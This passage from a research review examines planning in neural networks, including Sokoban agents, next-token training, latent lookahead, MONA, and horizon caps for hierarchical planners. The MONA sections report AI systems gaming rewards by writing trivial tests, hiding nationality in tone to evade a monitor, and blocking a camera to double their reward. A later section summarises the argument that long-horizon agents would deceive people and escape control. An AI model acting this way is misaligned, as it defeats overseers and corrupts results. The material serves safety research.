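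In a harder test, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction of a single move in about 24,000 positions from the most difficult standard levels. Changing the arrow for a box had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases on average, and many of the failures were directions that would have ruined the level. The figure was 82.5% when a position counted as a success if any of the three other directions worked without an obvious dead end. Changing the arrows for the agent's own walking worked much less often, at 7.1% on the first measure and 20.7% on the second.

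These results appear to contradict those of Bush and colleagues, who found walking easier to redirect than boxes. The difference is probably due to the levels used. The walking arrows seem to matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues' walking levels put all the boxes at the far end of the path, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues included positions in which the agent was pushing.

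### What extra time does

If the agent builds its plan over several passes, waiting should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five turns, which gave it 15 extra passes, and found that the map then predicted the agent's later behavior better. They also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more accurate maps solved more levels when they had time to wait.

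Their most specific test used levels with a corridor. The agent starts beside a box, with a target at the mouth of the corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. To avoid this, the agent has to trace the route back from the far end before it moves. With corridors two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To solve that many, it needed two extra turns when the corridors were 10 squares long and three when they were 14. In several levels with the longest corridors, the researchers watched the route grow backward until it reached the mouth, and then the plan for the first box changed. A fixed heuristic such as "keep corridors clear" wouldn't need more time for longer corridors.

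Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra turns raised their agent's success rate by 4.7%, but more than 16 slightly reduced the benefit. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra turns, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them.

Their agent also gives itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle and returning to where it started without touching a box, even though this lowers its reward. Most of these cycles begin within the first five moves of a level. The agent's plans are worse than usual when a cycle starts, and they improve about 60% faster during cycles than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to wait six turns removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced cycles with the same number of turns standing still, the agent made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least the next 30 steps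 in at least 60% of levels. Most of the benefit of circling therefore comes from the extra computation rather than the movement.

### How the weights build a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced much of this process to individual weights. Each of the DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as "path channels". A box-right channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. The plan can therefore be read directly from these channels, without a probe.

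They tested these labels by erasing what a channel had stored from earlier moves while letting it respond to the current board. Doing this to the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

The kernels that connect these channels build the route in stages:

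1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate a few squares beside each box and target.
2. Extension kernels copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker kernels start a turn, so routes tend to stay straight until something blocks them.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the route from growing through them.
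4. If a route leads to a dead end, the extension kernels carry the negative activity back along it and erase it, and another route can take its place.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the more active one wins.

The researchers checked the last stage on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the extension kernels and the competition in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

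Some path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others predict moves from there to the end of the episode. The long-term channels are useful when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. They hold the second box's direction until the first has passed, and the information then moves to a short-term channel. The agent learned this separation of near and distant moves without its designers building it in. It can also keep a plan for one box while it finishes with another, though the lower level of a hierarchical planner might do this too if it carried its state across subgoals. The agent has not learned a hierarchical planner, because its long-term channels only store later moves and don't direct the short-term channels.

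### Does the agent search?

The two groups initially disagreed about whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues thought the agent evaluated its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had not found a representation of each plan's value, and the levels on which the agent needed more thinking time were not the ones on which a standard search program examined more positions.

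The later analysis of the weights supports a position in between. The network represents competing routes at the same time and chooses between them. It also rejects routes that lead into obstacles, which is a form of evaluation. But the activity in the path channels doesn't measure how much reward a route would bring. Every move reduces the agent's reward, yet longer routes are no less active than short ones. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two. The network therefore performs a limited search over routes for boxes, testing whether a route works without calculating its value. Neither group has shown that the network compares complete solutions to a level.

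Explaining how the agent plans was also harder than showing that it plans. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their paper. On average, the team recovered 76% of the original findings. It did better on findings from probes than on findings about how plans form or how interventions change them. It did not discover that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends.

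### When depth sets the limit

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a network that also works backward from a goal but has no recurrence. They trained a six-layer transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to write the path from the root of a 16-point tree to a goal at the tip of a branch. The prompt listed the tree's connections in random order, followed by the goal and the root. Unlike the DRC, the model learned from correct answers. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

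To choose the first branch, the model has to work out which one leads to the goal. Its first layer stores each point's parent alongside the point and copies the goal to the position where the model will write next. The second layer looks up the goal's parent, the third looks up the parent of that point, and so on. With *L* layers, this procedure can climb *L* − 1 connections, which is five in this model. To test this account, the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same point at that stage of the climb. The model performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five connections.

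For longer paths, the model also climbs from several other points in parallel. It stores the resulting pieces of path at tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them where they overlap. Replacing these stored pieces had no effect when the goal was up to four connections away, little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The last two layers also favour branches that continue over ones that end immediately, which is a sensible guess when the goal is far away.

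The transformer gets another forward pass for each point it writes, but it has to choose the first branch in a single pass. The DRC can continue the same plan from one move to the next, so waiting three turns can make up for a corridor that is too long for its usual number of passes. But when Taufeeque and colleagues modified their DRC to run on larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors, it solved them only on boards up to 15 squares wide, however long it waited. The later study suggests that this is because long routes can be unstable. After the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the network could maintain longer routes and solved a level on a 40 × 40 board.

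Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, measured the trade-off between depth and time more directly. They trained recurrent Sokoban agents, which carry a state over between moves, and non-recurrent ones, which don't, giving both kinds about the same amount of computation per move. At the smallest budget, the best recurrent agent had four layers, while the best non-recurrent agent needed eight and still scored lower. The recurrent agents also did better at the two larger budgets. The researchers applied Bush and colleagues' probes to two of the recurrent agents and found that the one with four layers started with a more complete plan than the one with two. The smaller agent caught up within a few moves, and the two performed almost equally well.

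### One puzzle and a well-suited network

Recurrence makes planning easier, but an agent may be able to plan without it. Both groups report some evidence of plans in ResNet agents, and the ResNet that Guez and colleagues trained solved almost as many levels as the DRC. Recurrence alone isn't enough. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary LSTM, the agent solved only 74% of levels, and extra turns brought no comparable improvement.

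The memory's grid shape probably matters because it matches the puzzle. A box moves one square at a time, and a kernel passes information between neighbouring squares, so a network that learns to extend activity across its grid is already close to tracing routes. Sokoban is also unusually well suited to bidirectional search, as Bush and colleagues acknowledge, because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points. The whole board is visible and every move has a predictable result. An agent negotiating a contract would have none of these advantages. The DRC therefore shows that reward alone can produce planning in favourable conditions, but not that it usually does.

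There is less evidence from other networks and tasks. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on Boxoban. The transformer repeats one block of layers until its choice of move stops changing. Probes predicted the best future pushes more accurately after each repetition, and in levels that it solved, the agent used more repetitions when more pushes remained. This resembles the behaviour of the DRC, which is a different type of network. But the probes predicted the best pushes rather than the ones the agent went on to make, so they don't show that it had a plan and followed it.

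Bush and colleagues also have preliminary probe results from a simplified Pac-Man. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies a setting less like Sokoban, in which recurrent agents look for food and avoid predators while seeing only part of their surroundings. It reports that the agents' behaviour looks planned and that their internal states contain information about that behaviour. No one has yet traced a plan through the weights of such an agent, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban.

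## Does training on one step at a time prevent planning?

The Sokoban agent's training clearly favored planning, because it credited each move with all the reward that followed. Language models are first trained to predict the next token. This can also favor planning, even though each prediction covers only one token, because learning to predict later words also trains the computation at earlier positions, and predicting even one word can require looking ahead.

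### How later words train earlier computation

For a training text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{n+1}$, the loss is a sum with one term for each prediction:

$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j, \qquad \ell_j = -\log p_\theta(x_{j+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_j)$$

Each term is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Training changes the weights θ to reduce the sum. The model uses the same weights at every position, but to show where the training signal comes from, Wu and colleagues imagine a separate copy $\theta_i$ for each position *i*. The gradient is then

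$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \Big)$$

Here $\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i$ improves the prediction at position *i*, and each $\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$ improves a later prediction. The computation at position *i* can affect later predictions only through attention. If $h_i$ stands for all the activations at position *i* that later positions can read, then

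$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j = \left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}$$

So if a different $h_i$ would have improved a prediction 50 tokens later, training pushes the weights towards producing it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post by a writer known as janus, gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". When capacity is limited, training can reduce accuracy on an easy next word to improve harder predictions later.

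### What next-token training doesn't reward

During training, the model's prediction at one position can't make later tokens easier or harder to predict. The earlier tokens $x_1, \dots, x_j$ in the formula for $\ell_j$ come from the training text, not from the model, so the model receives the true token at the next position whatever it predicted. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose an essay in the training text opens with "Unemployment". Predicting "Once" would only make the model less accurate on the first word. It wouldn't make the next words easier to predict, even though "upon a time" would probably follow "Once", because the next input would still be "Unemployment".

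Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on janus's post, gave a more elaborate example. A model has to output a Fibonacci number and then the next one. The second prediction would be easier if the first output also included the preceding Fibonacci number, perhaps hidden in the decimal places, as in 55.0000000000034. But during training, the input for the second prediction contains the true number, 55, rather than the model's own output. The hidden digits would never help, and they would make the first prediction less accurate, so training would remove them.

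Next-token training rewards a model for preparing information in its activations for later predictions, but not for choosing words that make those predictions easier. The model can still learn to write text that looks planned, because the people who wrote the training text planned it. To predict a strong player's next chess move, a model may have to work out the replies to it. Similarly, a model can better predict "an" before "accountant" if it already represents "accountant" as a likely upcoming word. Because this improves the prediction of the article itself, training would reward this kind of backward planning even if the model received no training signal from later positions.

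### Cutting the gradient between positions

Wu and colleagues measured how much the training signal from later positions matters by removing it. In this "myopic" training, attention still reads earlier activations, but the loss at one position can't change how the model computes the activations at another. Such a model can't learn to pre-cache, but it can still use breadcrumbs, the features that earlier positions computed for their own predictions. They call the increase in loss over ordinary training the myopia gap.

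They first built a task that makes pre-caching useful. A two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers $x_n$, each with a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to copy the current number. When it is on, the model has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. If it calculated each sine when it read the number, it only has to add ten stored values. Otherwise, it has to calculate all ten sines at once.

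Ordinary training gave losses of 0.003 to 0.096, depending on *p*, while myopic training gave losses of 0.97 to 1.26. A model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sums. In the ordinary models, probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second, as expected if the model stores the sines in advance. This pattern appeared even when *p* was 0.01, although about 90% of the stored values would then never be needed.

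The effect in ordinary text was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch in four ways:

| How the model learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Training only for the present token, with earlier activations from a frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier activations | 5.33 |

The myopic model got about 94% of the benefit that earlier activations gave the ordinary model, so breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit. The third model could devote all its computation to the next token because another model had done the preparation, yet it gained only 0.02. The ordinary model therefore gives up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. However, the texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't detect preparation over longer distances.

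Larger models seem to rely more on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, using sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size. The researchers started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from undoing what those models had learned. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a similar trend in informal experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

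### Preparation without planning

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* later found a larger effect in very small models trained on children's stories. Their loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times the one in GPT-2. But this experiment also blocked gradients that Wu and colleagues had left in place, which let later predictions train the weights that convert earlier activations into a form attention can use, so some of the extra loss may come from poorly trained attention.

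Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. But pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked a passage's position in the story.

The same researchers also found that a model can learn information that doesn't help predict the next token, even when it gets no training signal from later predictions. Because every position uses the same weights, a calculation that helps at one position may also run at others where it has no use. They call this circuit sharing and measured its contribution in a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than squares that do. Both circuit sharing and pre-caching helped it learn to represent these squares, and circuit sharing had the larger estimated contribution. So when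 a probe finds information at a position that doesn't need it, that information may be a result of circuit sharing rather than preparation for later tokens.

A model can also pre-cache without planning. In one of their artificial tasks, a model reads random tokens and must identify which token most often came after "A". To do this, it has to record at each position whether the previous token was "A", which doesn't help it predict the next random token. Myopic models couldn't learn the task, so it requires pre-caching, but the model only records information about past tokens. It doesn't represent a future token or choose anything to reach it. The myopia gap measures every kind of preparation, including kinds that don't involve planning.

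A larger model may store more for later use without forming more expectations about particular future words. This helps reconcile the growing gap in larger models with the earlier finding that Gemma 2 mostly uses directly useful features to predict tokens further ahead. The researchers also removed features from Gemma 2 one at a time and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between these effects were more often related to code and other formal text. Code is also where Nainani and colleagues found causal evidence of planning.

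### A route the model can't learn to start

A model learns to prepare for later tokens through a training signal from those tokens, and that signal can disappear. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), using a route-finding task that looks easy. Several separate paths of equal length lead out from a centre. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then gives the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write the path between them.

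Only the first step requires a choice, because each later point has a single onward connection. To choose the right first step, the model could start at the goal and trace the path back to the centre. But teacher forcing makes the later steps easier to predict. The model is given the true previous point, finds it in the list of connections and copies the point that follows. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

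Once the model has learned the cheat, its loss on the later points is close to zero, so the only remaining signal for learning to trace the path back comes from the first step. That signal gives little guidance, because a model that traces most of the path correctly but makes one mistake does no better than one that guesses. If each of *l* steps could use any of *c* operations, the model may have to search through $c^l$ combinations to find the one that works.

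The models failed in this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new examples of the same task they chose the right path about as often as chance, or 20% of the time with five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

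Even models without pretraining learned the task when they had to write the path backward from the goal, because then there was no choice to make. The researchers also tried to prevent the cheat by replacing the true earlier points with a meaningless placeholder. The model then learned the whole path on some of the easier graphs, starting with the points nearest the goal, but on most graphs it couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this method didn't work consistently, though it treats the successes as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

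Next-token training doesn't always fail on such tasks. Brinkmann and colleagues used it to train a transformer that learned to work backward through a tree and chose the correct first branch almost every time. One likely reason is that its paths varied in length. A model can learn to trace short paths first and then extend the method to longer ones, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had to learn the whole procedure at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects story-writing, where a writer may need to decide on a character's backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but they haven't tested this.

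### Adding lookahead to training

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces latent lookahead, a method for training models to look ahead. Before the model writes a token, it feeds its final activations back in as if they were the next token, and repeats this τ times. Training compares the first of these hidden steps with the next true token, the second with the one after it, and so on. The hidden steps can all attend to one another, so what the model predicts for a later token can change its prediction for the next one.

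Sudoku shows why looking ahead might help. Judging by the numbers already in its row and column, the first blank might be either 1 or 3. If a later blank in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1. A model that fills in the blanks in order has to take account of the later blank before filling in the first.

Noci and colleagues tested the method on two-layer transformers. For comparison, they gave a model the same number of blank tokens before its answer, which added computation but didn't train the model to look ahead.

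| Task | Next-token training | With blank tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which of two points a starting point leads to | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The maze result is weak evidence because the gain over next-token training is only six of the 200 test mazes. The gains on the other tasks are larger, and extra depth doesn't explain them. A 32-layer network with ordinary training solved only 80% of the small Sudokus. Accuracy also fell when the researchers stopped earlier hidden steps from attending to later ones, which suggests that the model uses its predictions for later cells to fill in the first one.

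Latent lookahead hasn't yet improved general language models. When Noci and colleagues added it to pretrained models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, the results on maths and logic were mixed, and overall about as good as with ordinary training. The models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead after pretraining. The method still trains the model to match a fixed text, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing words that make its own later task easier.

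### Rewarding the whole output

Reinforcement learning can reward choices that help much later. The model writes a complete answer or carries out a whole task, and each token or action gets credit for the reward that follows, as in the Sokoban agent's training. Because the model's earlier output is context for what it does next, a useful definition at the start of a proof can receive credit for a correct result 1,000 tokens later. This may partly explain why instruction-tuned models tend to score higher than base models on rhyme planning, although instruction tuning doesn't always involve reinforcement learning.

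The same far-sighted credit can teach a model to cheat over several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. An agent takes actions that look harmless individually but together earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Their remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes what each action receives credit for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ receives credit for

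$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where *r* is the reward, *T* is the last step and γ determines how much future rewards count. Under MONA, it receives credit only for

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without waiting to see what happens. An agent trained this way can learn a long plan if the overseer understands why each step is useful, but it gets no reward for a first step whose only benefit comes from a trick the overseer hasn't foreseen.

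### What MONA stopped

In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for writing valid tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to earn. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

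In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the information in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion, and its decision followed the tone. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and the same change hardly affected it.

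In the longest task, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. The episode ended when a camera detected the box going in, so the agent could block the camera, push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. An agent that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to do this, while the MONA agent didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from the original data for a neural network version. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

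MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its judgement. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the final decision. The hidden signals returned, because summaries that passed these signals to the frozen model received more approval. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with a trained classifier. The best version produced no cheating, but the agent completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, which probably explains most of the failure.

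Even when MONA works, it can make good strategies harder to learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance, so MONA would have made it hard to learn.

### Why the agent can still look ahead

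Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of the training process, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the overseer's present approval, for example by making a bad action sound promising. The proof concerns what training rewards, not what the network computes. They note that an agent with short-sighted training can still behave in ways that work over long periods, just as next-token training produces coherent paragraphs.

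A network trained with MONA may still plan internally, for several reasons. In the programming task, one step is a whole response, such as a set of ten tests, so training still rewards planning across the tokens within it. The overseer also approves of actions that seem useful later, and an agent that can predict where its actions lead can more easily choose ones the overseer will like. MONA doesn't necessarily remove abilities that a language model gained in earlier training, and the model could even pursue a multi-step trick for reasons it acquired elsewhere. The experiments measured behaviour and reward, so they don't show how far ahead the agents looked.

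*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the base optimiser, the training algorithm that searches for good weights, from a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself runs an optimisation process. Safety properties of the training algorithm, such as short-sightedness (myopia), may not carry over to the network it produces. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a later forum post that Evan Hubinger co-wrote, argues that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but isn't enough to guarantee it.

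The post also shows that an agent can appear far-sighted even if it cares only about the present. Suppose that pressing a button earns an agent 1 point in this episode but loses it 10 in the next. An agent that values only this episode's reward might still refrain, as a far-sighted agent would, if it reasons that its predecessor in the previous episode thought the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably did too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, and it gets 0.

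An agent's actions alone can't establish whether it thinks ahead, because for any sequence of actions one can invent a short-sighted goal, such as "don't press the button", that would produce it. According to the post, nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

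## What does a cap on the top level of a hierarchical planner limit?

MONA shortens the period over which training credits an agent for the results of its actions. A more direct way to limit planning seems to be a cap, which is a fixed limit on how many subgoals ahead the top level of a hierarchical planner may search. How much the cap restricts the system depends on how the top level chooses subgoals and judges where they lead.

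### Actions that last many steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually chooses one action per time step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) added options, which are courses of action that can last many steps. An option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy that selects its actions, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. The upper level then chooses another option.

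To plan with options, the agent needs a model that predicts where each option will end and how much reward it will collect on the way. The best achievable value of a state *s* is then

$$V(s) = \max_o \, \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma^{k}\, V(s')\,\right]$$

where *r* is the reward that option *o* collects, *k* is the number of steps it lasts and *s′* is the state where it ends. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards.

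Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of four rooms and a reward for reaching one of the hallways between them. Their planner started with a value of zero everywhere except at the goal and applied the equation to every state in each round. Correct values spread by one cell per round when the planner considered only single moves. With options for walking to a hallway, they spread by one room per round, and the planner had a complete optimal policy after two rounds.

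### Managers and workers

Other designs train two policies together, a manager that sets goals and a worker that pursues them. Dayan and Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning, an early version of this idea, in 1992, and Vezhnevets and colleagues built a neural-network version in 2017. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, note that the 2017 system showed no clear benefit over an ordinary recurrent network. Their own system, Director, learns from camera images and works as follows:

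1. A world model, which is a network trained to predict what will happen next, turns the images into a state of 1,024 numbers.
2. Every eight steps, the manager outputs a short code, and a decoder turns the code into a goal in the same form as a state.
3. The worker receives the current state and the goal and chooses each action. Its reward depends on how similar the state becomes to the goal. In the standard version, it gets none of the task's own reward.

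Director doesn't search when it acts, because the manager produces each goal in a single pass. The explicit lookahead happens in training, when the world model generates imagined 16-step sequences, each long enough for two goals, and both policies learn from them. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Director's world model predicts only one step at a time, so the manager has no model that predicts directly from one goal to the next.

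### Searching over predicted states

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a design for machines that represent what they perceive and what they plan at several levels of abstraction, so they can plan over several time horizons. The design builds on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict a compact representation of a later observation instead of its pixels. In a hierarchical version, each level predicts further ahead than the one below. Two groups built working planners of this kind in 2026.

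*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, which receives an image of the present scene and an image of the goal. Its top level tries out many sequences of macro-actions. On a real robot arm, each macro-action is a vector of four numbers that stands for a stretch of movement. The top level looks for the sequence that minimises

$$\left\lVert z_g - F(l_1, \dots, l_H;\, z_1) \right\rVert_1$$

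Here $z_1$ and $z_g$ represent the current state and the goal, $l_1$ to $l_H$ are the macro-actions, and *F* predicts the state they lead to. The first predicted state on the way to the goal becomes the subgoal. The lower level then searches for ordinary movements that reach this subgoal. The robot carries out some of them, and the planner starts again.

The researchers set the top level's search horizon *H* for each task, at two subgoals for the robot arm, two to five for pushing a T-shaped block, and 25 to 47 for mazes. HWM picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of trials, whereas a flat planner with the same low-level world model never succeeded. To grasp the cup, the arm first has to move away from its final position, so a planner that looks for the shortest way to match the goal image gets stuck. When the researchers gave the flat planner an image of the grasp as an intermediate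 goal, it succeeded 80% of the time, so its main problem had been the missing subgoal.

HWM uses the same representation at both levels, whereas *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate one for each level. In its simulated tasks, a prediction at the lowest level covers five environment steps, and each higher level doubles that number. A three-level planner guided a four-legged robot through a maze in 73% of trials, while a flat planner succeeded in 18% and used more computation.

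### Why limit the horizon?

The main safety argument for shorter horizons, made in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), is that agents that plan far into the future have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. People might switch off an agent before it reaches a distant goal, so an agent that plans for that goal has a reason to stop them. Cohen and colleagues also think that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building long-term planning agents that are this capable and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

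The position paper *Position* (2025) argues that regulation should depend on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously. This related limit applies to what an agent does without human involvement, whereas a cap applies to how far ahead its planner searches.

Neither proposal is a cap on the top level of a hierarchical planner. HWM and H-JEPA limit the top level's search to suit their tasks and computing budgets, not for safety. The safety case for a cap is an inference from the concern about long-term planning. If the top level does the long-range planning, shortening its search might remove the dangerous planning and keep a capable lower level.

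A cap could also make the planner less useful. In the cup task, the top level needed two subgoals, one for grasping the cup and one for placing it. If it were limited to one, it might choose a subgoal that looks closer to the goal image but doesn't involve picking up the cup.

### A reward 1,000 steps away

Suppose the top level sets a subgoal every 10 steps and searches five subgoals ahead, so its search covers 50 steps. Capping the search at one subgoal reduces this to 10 steps.

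Many planners also use a value function to estimate the reward that will follow the last state of the search. If the search covers *n* subgoals, the score of a plan is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{i} r_i + \gamma^{n}\, V(s_n), \qquad V(s_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{j} r_{n+j}\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward on reaching the *i*-th subgoal, $s_n$ is the last state and γ is 0.99 per subgoal. Now consider a reward 100 subgoals away, or 1,000 steps. Without the cap, the search discounts it by $0.99^{5}$ and the value function by $0.99^{95}$. With the cap, the two factors are $0.99^{1}$ and $0.99^{99}$. Both products equal $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The capped planner searches a fifth as far, but the distant reward counts exactly as much as before.

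With the cap, the planner has to rely on its value function to account for steps 11 to 50, instead of predicting them with its world model. If the value function is poor, the planner may choose a path to a dead end that a longer search would have detected, but if it is exact, the cap doesn't change the choice. In Sutton and colleagues' equation, an agent that knows the true values and has accurate models of its options can behave as well as those options allow by comparing only its choices for the next option.

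The effect of a discount also depends on whether it applies per step or per subgoal. The options framework discounts once per elapsed step. At 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. A discount of 0.99 per ten-step subgoal is equivalent to about 0.999 per step. Two planners with the same listed discount can therefore value distant rewards very differently.

Director, for example, combines a short search with a long evaluation. Its imagined sequences last only 16 steps, and value functions estimate the reward beyond them. To train the manager, Hafner and colleagues shorten each sequence to one state per goal, then apply equations that include a discount of 0.99. This suggests that the discount applies once per goal, in which case a reward 800 steps away would have a weight of 0.37. Director learned to reach the goal in all four of the researchers' mazes, where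 an episode could last 3,000 steps and the robot received no reward until it got there. The flat agents failed in the larger mazes.

HWM and H-JEPA have no value function of this kind, but the distance to the goal image can have a similar effect, because the planner gives better scores to states that seem closer to the goal, even if the goal lies well beyond the end of the search. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this scoring contributes in the four-legged robot's maze. They let only the lowest level search, but measured the distance to the goal in a higher level's representation. With their two-level model, the robot succeeded in 31% of trials, compared with 18% for the separately trained flat planner.

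They suggest an explanation based on maps of these distances. At the lowest level, nearly all places in the maze looked equally far from the goal until the robot was close. At the higher levels, the distance increased smoothly along the corridors, which gave the search a direction. Some long-range guidance therefore came from the scoring, without any higher-level search. Searching with subgoals also helped, especially with three levels, where the full planner succeeded 73% of the time and the best scoring alone succeeded 22% of the time.

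### Three horizons

The planning horizon of a hierarchical planner can mean three different things:

- The **search horizon** is how far ahead the planner explicitly generates and compares possible futures.
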